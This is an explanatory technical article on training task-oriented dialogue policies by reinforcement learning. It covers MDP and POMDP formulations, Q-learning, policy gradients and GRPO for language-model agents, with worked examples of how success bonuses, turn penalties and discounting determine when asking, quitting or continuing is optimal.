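# Dialogue policies trained by reinforcement learning for task success and short conversations: their rewards and how they fail

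## How a conversation becomes a Markov decision process

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that helps a person do something, such as book a table or change a flight, by talking or typing. Its dialogue policy is the rule that picks the system's next action, such as asking a question, confirming something it may have misheard, answering, carrying out a task or ending the conversation. In industry, designers traditionally wrote this rule by hand as a flow chart. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, estimated that a designer can foresee around 100 or 1,000 situations, while a practical system often has 10¹⁰ or more possible actions. Since the late 1990s researchers have therefore also trained policies by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward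 over the whole conversation. The usual reward combines a bonus for completing the user's task with a small penalty for every turn.

Reinforcement learning requires the conversation to be modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 2000) described a dialogue system by its states, actions and strategy. With some assumptions about how states follow one another and the penalty for each step, designing a dialogue becomes an optimisation problem.

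### One turn through the system

Suppose a user tells a booking system that they want a cheap place to eat tonight. The system asks which part of town, and the user answers, "The centre, and Thai if possible." The system proposes a restaurant, the user accepts, and the system books the table. A turn is one system action and the user's reply, such as the question about the part of town and its answer.

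*Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (Gao, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) lays out the classical design, in which that answer passes through four modules. A language-understanding module turns the sentence into a short formal record that the user has given the area as centre and the food as Thai. Area, food and price are slots, the pieces of information the task needs. A state tracker adds the two new values to the price it already holds and looks up how many restaurants in the database match. The dialogue policy receives this summary and selects an action, in this case offering a particular restaurant. A generation module then puts the action into words. The policy never handles the user's wording or the system's, which keeps its choices few enough to learn.

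### States, actions and the return

An MDP has five ingredients, and the booking exchange contains all of them.

The *state* is the information available to the policy when it chooses an action. If the state records the actual value of every slot, the number of states grows quickly. With ten cuisines, five areas and three price ranges, where each slot is either empty or holds a value that has been merely heard or also confirmed, there are 21 × 11 × 7 = 1,617 states. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, report that the standard practice was to keep only the status of each slot: unknown, known or confirmed. Three slots then give 27 states. The *action* is a move the system can make, such as asking for the area, confirming the food or booking. The *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state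 $s$ leads to state $s'$. The *reward* $r_t$ is the number the system receives at step $t$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces a reward for each turn it is delayed.

A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Running it through one conversation produces a sequence of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

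With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives three turns from now is multiplied by 0.729, so discounting alone favours policies that finish early. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. The same policy can have different returns with different users, so training maximises the expected return, which is the average over possible conversations.

The transition probabilities in a dialogue come mostly from people, rather than from rules as in a board game. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that most methods model only the system as a decision-maker and treat the user as its environment. Suppose that when the system asks for the area, six users in ten give only the area, three add a cuisine, and one says something the system cannot use. Those proportions are the transition probabilities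 for that state and action. If the callers change, say to tourists who do not know the names of the districts, the decision process changes too, even if the system stays the same. A policy can therefore be optimal only for a particular population of users with particular habits.

The usual formulation also assumes those habits don't change over time. Paek and Chickering, in *The Markov Assumption in Spoken Dialogue Management*, find this reasonable for a service with many users, whose individual differences average out, but doubtful for a system that serves the same few people, who may change their minds about how they want it to behave.

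### The Markov assumption

The word "Markov" stands for a restriction on the state. Given the current state and action, the earlier course of the conversation must make no further difference to what comes next:

$$P(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots, s_0, a_0) = P(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The restriction buys a great deal. It lets one compute the value of a state, meaning the best expected return from there on, out of the values of the states that can follow it:

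$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. This equation, called the Bellman equation, lets an algorithm work state by state instead of comparing all possible conversations in full.

The 27-state booking system violates the Markov assumption. Suppose it has asked for the area twice without getting a usable answer. The state is still "area unknown", as it was at the start, but a user who hears the question a third time is far more likely to hang up than one who hears it for the first time. Designers fix this by adding the relevant history to the state, for instance a count of failed attempts. Adding one counter per slot, with the values none, one, and two or more, increases the number of states from 27 to 729.

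Paek and Chickering were not satisfied with the answer that the state can always summarise the conversation so far. Speakers build up shared knowledge over a whole conversation, and designers rarely know in advance which variables the state needs to capture it. They tested this on a simulated voice-controlled web browser, where a session lasted at most three utterances and the system could execute the top-ranked command, ask for confirmation, ask for a repetition or give up. A learning program selected the state variables from the data. They compared models that used one, two or no previous steps with a "cumulative" model that could use everything so far and predicted the total reward directly.

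The model with no memory did worse than a baseline that always executed the top guess, because it could not distinguish having asked for a repetition from having asked for a confirmation. The model that looked back two steps produced exactly the same actions as the one that looked back one. The Markov models led for the first 500 of 1,000 trials, but the cumulative model finished with the highest total, using 9 variables where the full one-step model used 90. This result does not count against the Markov assumption, because the cumulative model included no variables from earlier utterances, although they were available. It differed from the others in predicting the total reward. Paek and Chickering declined to generalise from so small a task. The memoryless model's result is stronger evidence, and it supports the designers' practice of adding history.

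### Misheard input and the belief state

So far the state has been known, but speech recognition errors often make it uncertain. Williams reports that in systems in commercial use at AT&T around 2010, the recogniser's top guess was right 92.1% of the time after yes/no questions and 77.6% of the time when callers named a city and state. Recognisers attach a confidence score to each guess, but any cut-off on that score admits some errors and rejects some correct guesses. An error can also disrupt later turns. In one conversation that Williams reproduces, a travel system asked for the caller's full name, the recogniser returned "Athens in Akron", and the system asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or Athens in Greece. Several turns later it was still trying to work out where the trip began.

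The remedy is to treat the true state as hidden and the recogniser's output as a noisy observation of it. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In place of a single state the system keeps a belief state $b$, a probability for every state it might be in. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, give the update after action $a$ and new observation $o'$:

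$$b'(s') = \eta \, P(o' \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts which state the conversation has probably moved to, the factor in front of it weights each possible state by how well that state explains the observation, and $\eta$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a user is equally likely to want Thai or Turkish food. The recogniser outputs "Thai" for 80% of users who say Thai and 30% of those who say Turkish; otherwise it outputs "Turkish". After one "Thai", the probability that the user wants Thai is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73. If the system asks again and gets a second "Thai", the probability rises to about 0.88. If it gets "Turkish" instead, the probability falls to 0.43 and the system is still unsure, whereas a system that keeps only the latest guess would switch from Thai to Turkish.

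The policy now maps belief states to actions. The rewards for a right booking, a wrong one and an extra turn determine whether a probability of 0.73 is high enough to book or the system should ask another question. Belief states also restore the Markov property, since a correctly computed belief already contains everything that earlier observations reveal about the current state.

Williams illustrates the benefit with a toy travel system of three cities. The hidden state has 1,944 possible values, each combining the user's goal, what the user actually said, and a record of what the system has asked and confirmed. As simulated recognition errors became more frequent, every policy earned less reward, but the POMDP policy's advantage over an ordinary MDP policy that tracked one hypothesis grew. Realistic systems are much too large to solve exactly. Young and colleagues describe the usual compromise,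 in which the system tracks beliefs in full but the policy receives a compressed version, typically 5 to 25 features such as the probability of the most likely value in each slot.

### Two ways of learning

Value-based methods estimate how good each action is in each state. Q-learning, among the simplest, stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for every pair: the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The numbers start out arbitrary. After each turn, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the program moves one of them a little:

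$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \big]$$

Suppose that asking for the area currently has a value of 2, that the turn earns a reward of −1, and that the best action in the following state has a value of 5. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 and no discounting, the new value is 2 + 0.1 × (−1 + 5 − 2) = 2.2. Repeated updates spread the effect of the final bonus back one turn at a time, from the end of the conversation to its opening. The finished policy takes the action with the highest value. To find good actions during training, the program must also try ones that look unpromising, so it acts at random with some probability ε, which starts at 1 and declines to 0.1 in the scheme that Schatzmann and colleagues describe.

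Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a formula with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that gives each action a probability. The program holds a batch of conversations, computes the return $G$ of each, and changes $\theta$ so that the actions in better-than-usual conversations become more probable and those in worse ones less so:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t (G - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

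$J$ is the expected return, and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the return expected anyway. The method needs no table of states, so it suits very large state spaces. Its weakness is noise, because a lucky conversation raises the probability of every action in it, including the poor ones, and these errors cancel only over many conversations. Young and colleagues estimate that one such method, the natural actor-critic algorithm, needs around 100,000 dialogues.

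### When the policy is a language model

None of the definitions involves slots, and the same framework is now used to train language models that talk to users and operate software tools. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast this with earlier reinforcement learning on language models, where the decision process had a single step in which the model saw one prompt, gave one response and received one score. A tool-using agent takes many steps, and each action is either text or a tool call.

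*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a customer-service benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an online shop or an airline. When the agent calls a tool, for example to look up an order, ordinary program code reads or changes the database, and the same call on the same database always has the same effect. When the agent sends a message, a second language model writes the customer's reply from instructions the agent cannot see, and that reply can differ from one run to the next. The randomness in the transitions therefore comes from the user, as it did in the restaurant example.

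The state is now the text itself. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which concerns agents that write software, defines it as the prompt plus the full history of tool calls and their outputs. Because this state includes all of the visible history, it can't violate the Markov assumption by leaving out earlier events, and designers no longer have to choose which variables to include. But almost no two conversations share a state after the opening, so Q-values can't be stored in a table. The user's goal also remains hidden. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) therefore models tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, as a POMDP whose hidden state contains the user's goal and the database. No separate module computes a belief state, so any estimate of the goal has to form inside the network as it processes the transcript.

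Many of these agents learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, applied it to tau-bench tasks with GPT-4o playing the customer. The agent attempts each task eight times, in eight separate conversations of at most 30 turns. An attempt earns $r = 1$ if it completes the task and 0 if it does not. Each attempt $i$ then gets an "advantage", its reward relative to the rest of the group:

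$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

If two of the eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the text the agent produced in the two successes and lowers the probability of its text in the six failures. A clip removes the incentive to move the probabilities far in one step, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Zhao and colleagues also mask the customer's messages and the tool outputs so that the agent doesn't learn to imitate text it didn't write.

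GRPO uses the group mean as the baseline $b$. Other methods train a second network, a critic, to estimate the baseline, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that this critic is typically as large as the model being trained. GRPO needs no critic, but it compares whole attempts, so in its basic form it reinforces a needless question in a successful conversation as much as the step that solved the problem. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no direction for learning. A model that never succeeds would therefore never start to improve, which makes it valuable to prepare the model before reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues, for example, first trained their models to imitate about two thousand synthetic conversations.

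### Why training uses a simulated user

All these methods learn by trial and error, so they perform badly at first. A booking system that acts at random will ask for the cuisine repeatedly or reserve a table the user didn't want. Kwan and colleagues note that a badly initialised policy discourages real users from continuing, and that its early learning is slow because it rarely succeeds. Training with real users can also take too long. At three minutes each, 100,000 conversations would take 5,000 hours. The NJFun system did learn from real callers, but it had very few states and choices.

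According to Schatzmann and colleagues, several groups between about 1998 and 2002 estimated the transition probabilities from a corpus of recorded conversations. They counted how often action $a$ in state $s$ had led to $s'$ and divided by how often the system had taken $a$ in $s$. If the recorded system never took an action in a given state, the estimate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. For example, if the system always asked for the area first, no amount of such data can show how its users would have answered an open question, and the best policy may well begin with one. The corpora were also tiny for the purpose, typically around a thousand annotated dialogues, and one group's state space was on the order of 10⁸⁷.

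During training, the policy converses with a user simulator, a program given a goal such as finding a cheap Thai meal in the centre. The simulator replies to each system action using rules, statistics learned from a corpus or, in recent work, a language model. It can produce as many conversations as training requires, and designers can change the states and actions without collecting new data. Zhao and colleagues trained on 165 tasks, with eight attempts at each task in each of 25 passes, for a total of about 33,000 simulated conversations.

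The simulator also replaces the user's behavior with its own, which determines the transition probabilities that the policy learns to exploit. Some of this behavior is unusually convenient for the policy. For example, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) observes that the simulated user in tool-agent benchmarks has the full task from the start.

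## What a success bonus and a cost per turn make optimal

For a given population of users, the reward determines which policy is best. In its common form it pays 20 points for success and takes away one point for every turn. Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*, used this form to compare learning algorithms on simulated restaurant search and laptop shopping:

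$$R = 20 \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{success}) - T$$

$T$ is the number of turns, capped at 25, and $\mathbb{1}(\text{success})$ is 1 if the system fulfilled the user's goal and 0 otherwise. A six-turn conversation scores 14 points if it succeeds and −6 if it fails. Gao and colleagues give a variant with 30 points for success, −10 for failure and −1 per turn, under which the same two conversations score 24 and −16. Lipton, Li and colleagues (2016) used the same failure and turn penalties in *BBQ-Networks*, for a system that books cinema tickets, but gave 40 points for success.

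All three have the same structure. Let $B$ be the bonus for success, $F$ the penalty for failure and $c$ the cost of a turn. A policy that succeeds with probability $p$ and takes $\bar T$ turns on average has the expected return

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = pB - (1-p)F - c\bar T = p(B+F) - F - c\bar T$$

The term $-F$ is the same for every policy, so the rewards affect which policy is optimal only through the ratio of $B+F$ to $c$. For a given $c$, rewards of 30 for success and −10 for failure therefore make the same policies optimal as rewards of 40 and 0.

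### When another question pays

Suppose a question adds one turn and raises the probability of success by $\Delta$. It adds $\Delta(B+F)$ to the expected return and costs $c$, so it pays only if

$$\Delta > \frac{c}{B+F}$$

The threshold is 5 percentage points (1/20) under the 20-point reward, 2.5 points (1/40) under the 30/−10 reward, and 2 points under Lipton and colleagues' reward.

If the user is initially equally likely to want Thai or Turkish food and the recogniser has output "Thai" once, booking a Thai restaurant now succeeds with probability 0.727. Asking again and then booking whichever cuisine is more likely raises that probability to 0.773. The gain of 4.5 percentage points is enough to justify the extra question under the 30/−10 reward but seems to fall just short under the 20-point reward.

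That calculation covers only one more question. The system could also ask a third time whenever the first two answers conflict, which happens in about a third of cases. This plan succeeds with probability 0.832 and takes 1.34 extra turns on average. At 5 percentage points per turn, it must raise the success rate by 6.7 points to break even, and it raises it by 10.5. The best policy therefore asks again under both rewards. The break-even rule applies to a whole plan, so a question that fails it alone can still be worth asking because of what the system can do with the answer, which the Bellman equation takes into account.

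The same exchange rate appears in Casanueva and colleagues' results for restaurants in Cambridge, where 15% of user meanings were corrupted before reaching the policy. A handwritten policy succeeded in 96.7% of conversations and averaged 11.0 points. A policy trained with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network in place of the table, succeeded in 93.4% and averaged 11.9. The reward formula implies that their conversations lasted 8.34 and 6.78 turns on average. Compared with the handwritten policy, the trained policy lost 0.66 points because its success rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, but gained 1.56 points because its conversations were 1.56 turns shorter. It therefore earned a higher average reward even though it failed twice as many users.

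The turn penalty is also the same whether a question is useful or pointless, so a policy that occasionally repeats itself loses very little reward. *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2018) includes a simulated conversation in which a travel system asks when the user wants to travel, gets an answer and asks again. The user protests, "You already knew that!" The conversation still scores 17 points, compared with 18 if the system hadn't repeated the question.

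Recent work on language models that ask clarifying questions uses similar rewards. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives a whole conversation the reward $F_1 - \lambda L$, where $F_1$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the final answer covers what the user wanted without adding unsupported assumptions, $L$ is the number of questions, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each question. A question increases the reward if it raises $F_1$ by more than $\lambda$. An immediate answer can earn partial credit, so stopping early is less drastic here than ending a conversation before booking the table a user wants. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarification, also subtracts a penalty from the value of the outcome, but this penalty grows with the number of tokens the assistant uses, so a long question is penalized more than a short one. It subtracts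 further penalties for other faults, such as redundant questions.

### When giving up pays

Under the 20-point reward, a success at turn 25 scores 20 − 25 = −5. If the policy can end the conversation with its first action, saying goodbye immediately scores −1, which is better than continuing to a certain success at turn 25. The two options score the same if the success comes at turn 21. Under the 30/−10 reward, the success at turn 25 scores +5 and the immediate goodbye scores −11, so a certain success is worth pursuing up to the turn limit.

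A policy rarely knows at the outset how a conversation will go, and the decision to give up usually comes in the middle. The turns already spent are lost either way. If the best way of continuing succeeds with probability $p$ and takes $n$ more turns on average, while a goodbye takes one, then continuing is better when

$$p(B+F) > c(n-1)$$

With 11 turns to go, the policy should continue only if the chance of success is above 50% under the 20-point reward, or above 25% under the 30/−10 reward.

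Both $p$ and $n$ depend on when the policy gives up. Suppose that 60% of users with a certain kind of request succeed at turn 10 and the others never do. A policy that keeps going until turn 25 earns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−25) = −4 on average, so it would do better to turn all of these users away immediately. If it can instead give up at turn 11 on those who have not succeeded, it earns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−11) = 1.6 on average, which makes it worthwhile to attempt the request and serve the 60%.

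### The day-and-month example

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert used a small example dialogue to show how the best policy changes with the costs. The system must fill in a form with a day and a month. It can ask for the day, ask for the month, ask for the whole date in one open question, or submit the form and end the conversation. The textbook chapter *Dialogue and Conversational Agents* counts 411 states: 366 complete dates, 12 with only a month, 31 with only a day, an initial state and a final state.

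The example uses costs, which the system tries to minimise, rather than rewards. Each interaction costs $W_i$, including the one that closes the conversation. Each wrong value in the submitted form costs $W_e$ and each missing value $W_f$. The recogniser gets a value wrong with probability $p_1$ after the open question and $p_2$ after a narrow one, and $p_2$ is normally lower. Barzilay (2004), in *Dialogue Systems*, a set of lecture slides, lists the expected cost of three strategies:

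- Closing at once: $C_1 = W_i + 2W_f$
- One open question: $C_2 = 2W_i + 2p_1W_e$
- Two narrow questions: $C_3 = 3W_i + 2p_2W_e$

The system can also use a mixed strategy, asking for the day and then submitting the form without a month. The cost of this strategy, $2W_i + p_2W_e + W_f$, is exactly halfway between $C_1$ and $C_3$, so it can never be lower than both.

Let $W_i = 1$, $W_e = 10$ and $W_f = 6$. Then closing at once costs 13, asking the open question costs $2 + 20p_1$, and asking the narrow questions costs $3 + 20p_2$.

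| Error rate, open question ($p_1$) | Error rate, narrow question ($p_2$) | Close at once | One open question | Two narrow questions | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 13 | 4.0 | 4.6 | One open question |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 13 | 8.0 | 5.0 | Two narrow questions |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 13 | 16.0 | 15.0 | Close at once |
| 0.53 | 0.52 | 13 | 12.6 | 13.4 | One open question |

Two narrow questions are better than one open question when $p_1 - p_2 > W_i / 2W_e$, a threshold of 0.05 here. This is the break-even rule again, because the longer conversation takes one more turn and must improve accuracy enough to offset the penalty for that turn.

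Closing at once follows from the weights. Asking for a value carries a penalty of 1 plus an expected 10 × $p_2$ for errors, while leaving it blank carries a penalty of 6. Once more than half the answers to narrow questions are wrong, a blank form has a lower expected penalty than one filled in by asking those questions.

The published condition for closing at once is $p_2 > (W_f - W_i)/W_e$, or $p_2 > 0.5$ with these weights. It comes from comparing closing with the two narrow questions and leaves out the open question. Closing is cheaper than the open question only if

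$$p_1 > \frac{2W_f - W_i}{2W_e}$$

which is 0.55 here, and both conditions have to hold. The last row of the table meets the published condition, since $p_2$ is 0.52, yet the open question is cheapest. The published condition is sufficient by itself only when the narrow questions are at least as good as the open one.

### The air-travel experiment

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert then let a program learn a strategy for a larger task, giving information about flights. The system could greet the user, ask for a further constraint such as an airline, ask the user to relax one, query the database, present the results or close the conversation. Barzilay gives the cost it had to minimise:

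$$C = W_i N_i + W_r N_r + W_o f_o(N_o) + W_s F_s$$

$N_i$ is the length of the interaction, $N_r$ is the number of records retrieved from the database, $f_o(N_o)$ is the cost of presenting the results, and $F_s$ is a crude measure of success, with its sign set so that failure raises the total cost. The designers choose each weight $W$.

The program trained with a simulated user whose behaviour was estimated from a corpus of air-travel dialogues. This user's response depended only on the system's current action, with one probability distribution for the kind of response and another for the values in it. Learning took tens of thousands of simulated conversations, according to *Dialogue and Conversational Agents*, and the program explored 111 states.

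The system first learned to close the conversation immediately. After a sequence of other strategies, it finally learned to behave like a recognisable information service. It greeted the user, asked for search constraints and queried the database. If nothing matched, it asked the user to relax a constraint and queried again. Then it presented the results and closed the conversation.

The system learned these steps without being programmed to take them, and each can be traced to a cost. The penalty for failure gives it a reason to present results, since closing immediately would avoid every other cost except that of a single interaction. The costs of retrieval and presentation explain why it asks for constraints. A query with few constraints returns a long list of flights, and asking about the departure time adds less cost than retrieving and presenting the whole list. An empty result would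 leave the system with nothing to present, so the penalty for failure also justifies an extra turn in which the user relaxes a constraint. Because every interaction adds a cost, the system stops asking questions once another constraint would save less than the question adds, and it ends the conversation after presenting the results.

This formula gives no reward for politeness, so a greeting that brought no information would waste a turn. The greeting can be part of an optimal strategy only if the simulated user tends to reply with some of the request.

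### Discounting as a hidden turn penalty

*Hybrid Code Networks* (2017), which includes a simulated system for phoning contacts by name, uses no turn penalty there and relies on discounting to keep conversations short. A completed call earns 1 and anything else 0. With a discount factor of 0.95, a success at turn $T$ has the return

$$G = 0.95^{\,T-1}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a success bonus of 20 points is worth 18.3 points at turn 10 and 15.7 at turn 25. With a factor of 0.95, it is worth 12.6 and 5.8. Delaying success from the first turn to the second reduces the bonus by 0.2 points at 0.99 and by 1 point at 0.95, so a factor of 0.95 is initially as strong as the usual turn penalty of 1. Its effect weakens as the conversation goes on, and a delay from turn 24 to turn 25 reduces the bonus by only 0.3 points.

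Discounting also changes the break-even rule. If failure earns nothing and there is no separate turn penalty, a question that delays the outcome by one turn multiplies the expected return by $\gamma$. The question is worth asking if it raises the probability of success from $p$ to more than $p/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, that means from 50% to at least 52.6%, or from 90% to at least 94.7%. A policy that is unlikely to succeed should therefore ask more readily than one that is nearly sure of success, whereas an explicit turn penalty requires the same increase in probability from both.

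The larger difference is that an explicit turn penalty can make giving up optimal, while discounting alone cannot. With a penalty, every extra turn of a hopeless conversation lowers the return. With discounting alone, a failure is worth 0 however long it takes, and a late success is worth less than an early one but still more than 0. Quitting is therefore never better than trying, even at turn 25 with a 1% chance of success.

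Many systems combine discounting with a turn penalty. Casanueva and colleagues trained with both, using a discount factor of 0.99, although they reported the undiscounted score. Under the 20-point reward without discounting, a guaranteed success is worth more than an immediate goodbye if it comes by turn 20. That limit falls to turn 19 with a factor of 0.99 and to turn 15 with 0.95. A designer who picks 0.95 because it is customary therefore makes the policy noticeably quicker to give up.

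Discounting is also used with language-model agents. *UserRL* (2025) tests several ways of assigning credit to the turns of a conversation. In one of them, each turn receives the discounted sum of the rewards from that turn on, so an opening turn receives less the later success comes. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO on tau-bench tasks with an all-or-nothing reward that has no turn penalty, so completing a task at turn 30 earns the same reward as completing it at turn 3.

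### Optimal quitting and unfinished learning

A policy that hangs up on every user may be optimal under its reward, or it may be undertrained. If it is optimal, more training will not help and the designer has to change the reward, but if it is undertrained, the reward may be fine.

The first strategy in the air-travel experiment belongs to the second case, since the program later found a better one. Learners tend to pass through this stage because the value of a question depends on what the policy does with the answer. An untrained booking policy might, after asking for the cuisine, succeed 2% of the time and take 15 turns on average. Under the 20-point reward, its question is worth 0.4 − 15 = −14.6, while saying goodbye is worth −1, so goodbye is the right choice for a policy that would handle the rest of the conversation so badly. The question gains value only as the later turns improve,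 and if the program explores too little by then, it may never discover that asking has become the better choice.

Lipton and colleagues ran into a severe form of this problem. Their ticket-booking system had 39 actions, and a learner that explored at random did not succeed once in thousands of conversations. When every conversation fails, the learner can find out only that short failures score higher than long ones, and the best score it can find is −11, for ending the conversation at once. Without changing the reward, they took 100 conversations by a crude handwritten agent, which succeeded 18.3% of the time, and added them before training to the stored experience from which the program learns. They found that even one successful example could get learning started. Their best agent then succeeded in 50.3% of conversations and averaged 10.7 points, so quitting at once was never optimal under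 this reward.

Saying goodbye immediately scores −1, so any policy that scores higher, learned or not, shows that saying goodbye immediately isn't optimal. Casanueva and colleagues' handwritten policy averaged at least 5.3 points in each of their 18 test settings. Some learned policies did far worse. In the laptop domain, with 15% of meanings corrupted and no restrictions on which actions were available, a policy trained with the policy-gradient method A2C succeeded in 27.3% of conversations and averaged −6.0 points. Saying goodbye at the first turn would have raised its score by five points but eliminated all its successes. That would still have been far from optimal, since the handwritten policy averaged 8.7 points in the same setting.

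Researchers cannot always tell whether a policy ends conversations early because its reward favors doing so or because training failed. *IAI MovieBot 2.0* (2024) describes a film-recommendation system whose A2C policy had very little success and very short conversations. The developers suspected that the policy was ending conversations within the first few utterances, before it could recommend anything. A DQN policy succeeded more often on the same task, which makes a training failure plausible. But the DQN policy could still have earned less total reward if its extra successes took too many extra turns.

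A bias in the learning algorithm can also make a program quit early. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate demonstrations, includes two environments for detecting this bias. In both, the program can keep moving between two states or end the episode. Each step earns −1 in the first environment, so ending early is right, and +1 in the second, so ending early is wrong. An algorithm biased towards ending does well on the first and badly on the second, so testing it only on the first would miss the bias.

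Changing the reward is the more drastic remedy. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) studies simulated bodies that learn to move, where a program penalized at every step can get stuck ending the episode as soon as possible. It describes two fixes, an extra penalty for ending the episode or a bonus for every step that continues it. In a dialogue, the bonus would counteract the turn penalty. The extra penalty would keep the policy talking, even to users it cannot help. Suppose the policy loses 1 point per turn and 10 more for saying goodbye, but nothing extra for running out of turns. With ten turns left and no chance of success, it loses 10 points by talking until the limit and 11 by saying goodbye, so the optimal policy keeps talking.

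## Choosing the weight between success and brevity

With a bonus of 20 points for success and a penalty of 1 point per turn, an extra turn raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. That threshold may not be the right one. *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) describes two opposite errors. When success has too much weight, the policy has little reason to avoid irritating actions, such as repeating itself, as long as the conversation eventually succeeds. When success has too little weight, the policy offers solutions before finding out what the user wants.

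Suppose a booking system loses 1 point for each turn. With a bonus of 100 points for success, an extra turn is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 1 percentage point. If the system is 98% sure that it heard the cuisine correctly, and a confirmation would make it almost certain, the best policy asks the user to confirm. With a bonus of 5 points, an extra turn has to raise the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. If asking for the area would raise the chance of a suitable restaurant from 70% to 85%, the best policy skips the question and proposes a restaurant somewhere in the city.

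### Searching for the weight

The direct way to find a good weight is to train a separate policy for each candidate and compare them, which takes a great many simulated conversations. Ultes and colleagues reduced the number by training one policy that works for any weight. Their procedure has five steps:

1. They split the reward into two parts, with weights $w_s$ and $w_l$ that add up to 1: $R = w_s \cdot 40 \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{success}) - w_l \cdot 2T$. Equal weights give the usual 20-point reward.
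2. They make the weights an input to the Q-function, alongside the belief state and the action. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the value at one point from the values at similar points, estimates this function. What the program learns with a success weight of 0.6 therefore also informs its estimates at 0.7.
3. Before each training conversation, the program draws weights at random. It scores the finished conversation with those weights and updates the Q-function.
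4. After 3,000 conversations, they test the policy at nine success weights from 0.1 to 0.9. As the weight increases, the success rate climbs and then reaches a plateau.
5. They pick a weight by hand, a little way onto the plateau, taking the length of the conversations into account. Then they rescale the reward so that a turn again costs 1 point, and train an ordinary policy with it.

The rescaled bonus is $20\,w_s/(1-w_s)$, so a success weight of 0.6 gives a bonus of 30 points and a weight of 0.7 gives about 47.

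Ultes and colleagues applied this to six simulated search tasks in which 15% of user meanings were corrupted before reaching the policy. The table compares policies trained for 4,000 conversations using either the usual bonus of 20 or the bonus the researchers selected.

| Task | Possible search constraints | Selected bonus | Success with 20 | Success with selected bonus | Turns with 20 | Turns with selected bonus |
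|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 3 | 14 | 88.8% | 86.2% | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 5 | 30 | 75.1% | 79.8% | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 6 | 47 | 62.4% | 65.7% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 6 | 30 | 66.7% | 69.4% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Televisions | 6 | 30 | 75.7% | 80.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Laptops | 11 | 47 | 44.6% | 54.6% | 7.5 | 8.7 |

(For the two San Francisco tasks, the weights listed in the paper's text correspond to bonuses of 30 for restaurants and 47 for hotels, the reverse of its results.)

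In five of the six tasks, the larger bonus raised the success rate by between 2.7 and 10 points, and conversations grew by at most 1.2 turns. The larger bonus seems both to have traded some brevity for success and to have made learning easier, perhaps because successes stood out more clearly against the turn penalties. Scored with the original 20-point reward, the laptop policy trained with a bonus of 47 earns 0.546 × 20 − 8.7 = 2.2 points, while the policy trained with a bonus of 20 earns 1.4. The larger bonus also gave higher scores on this reward for televisions and for hotels in both cities. Discounting aside, no policy can outscore the optimal one on the 20-point reward, so the policies trained with a bonus of 20 had not reached their optimum in these four tasks.

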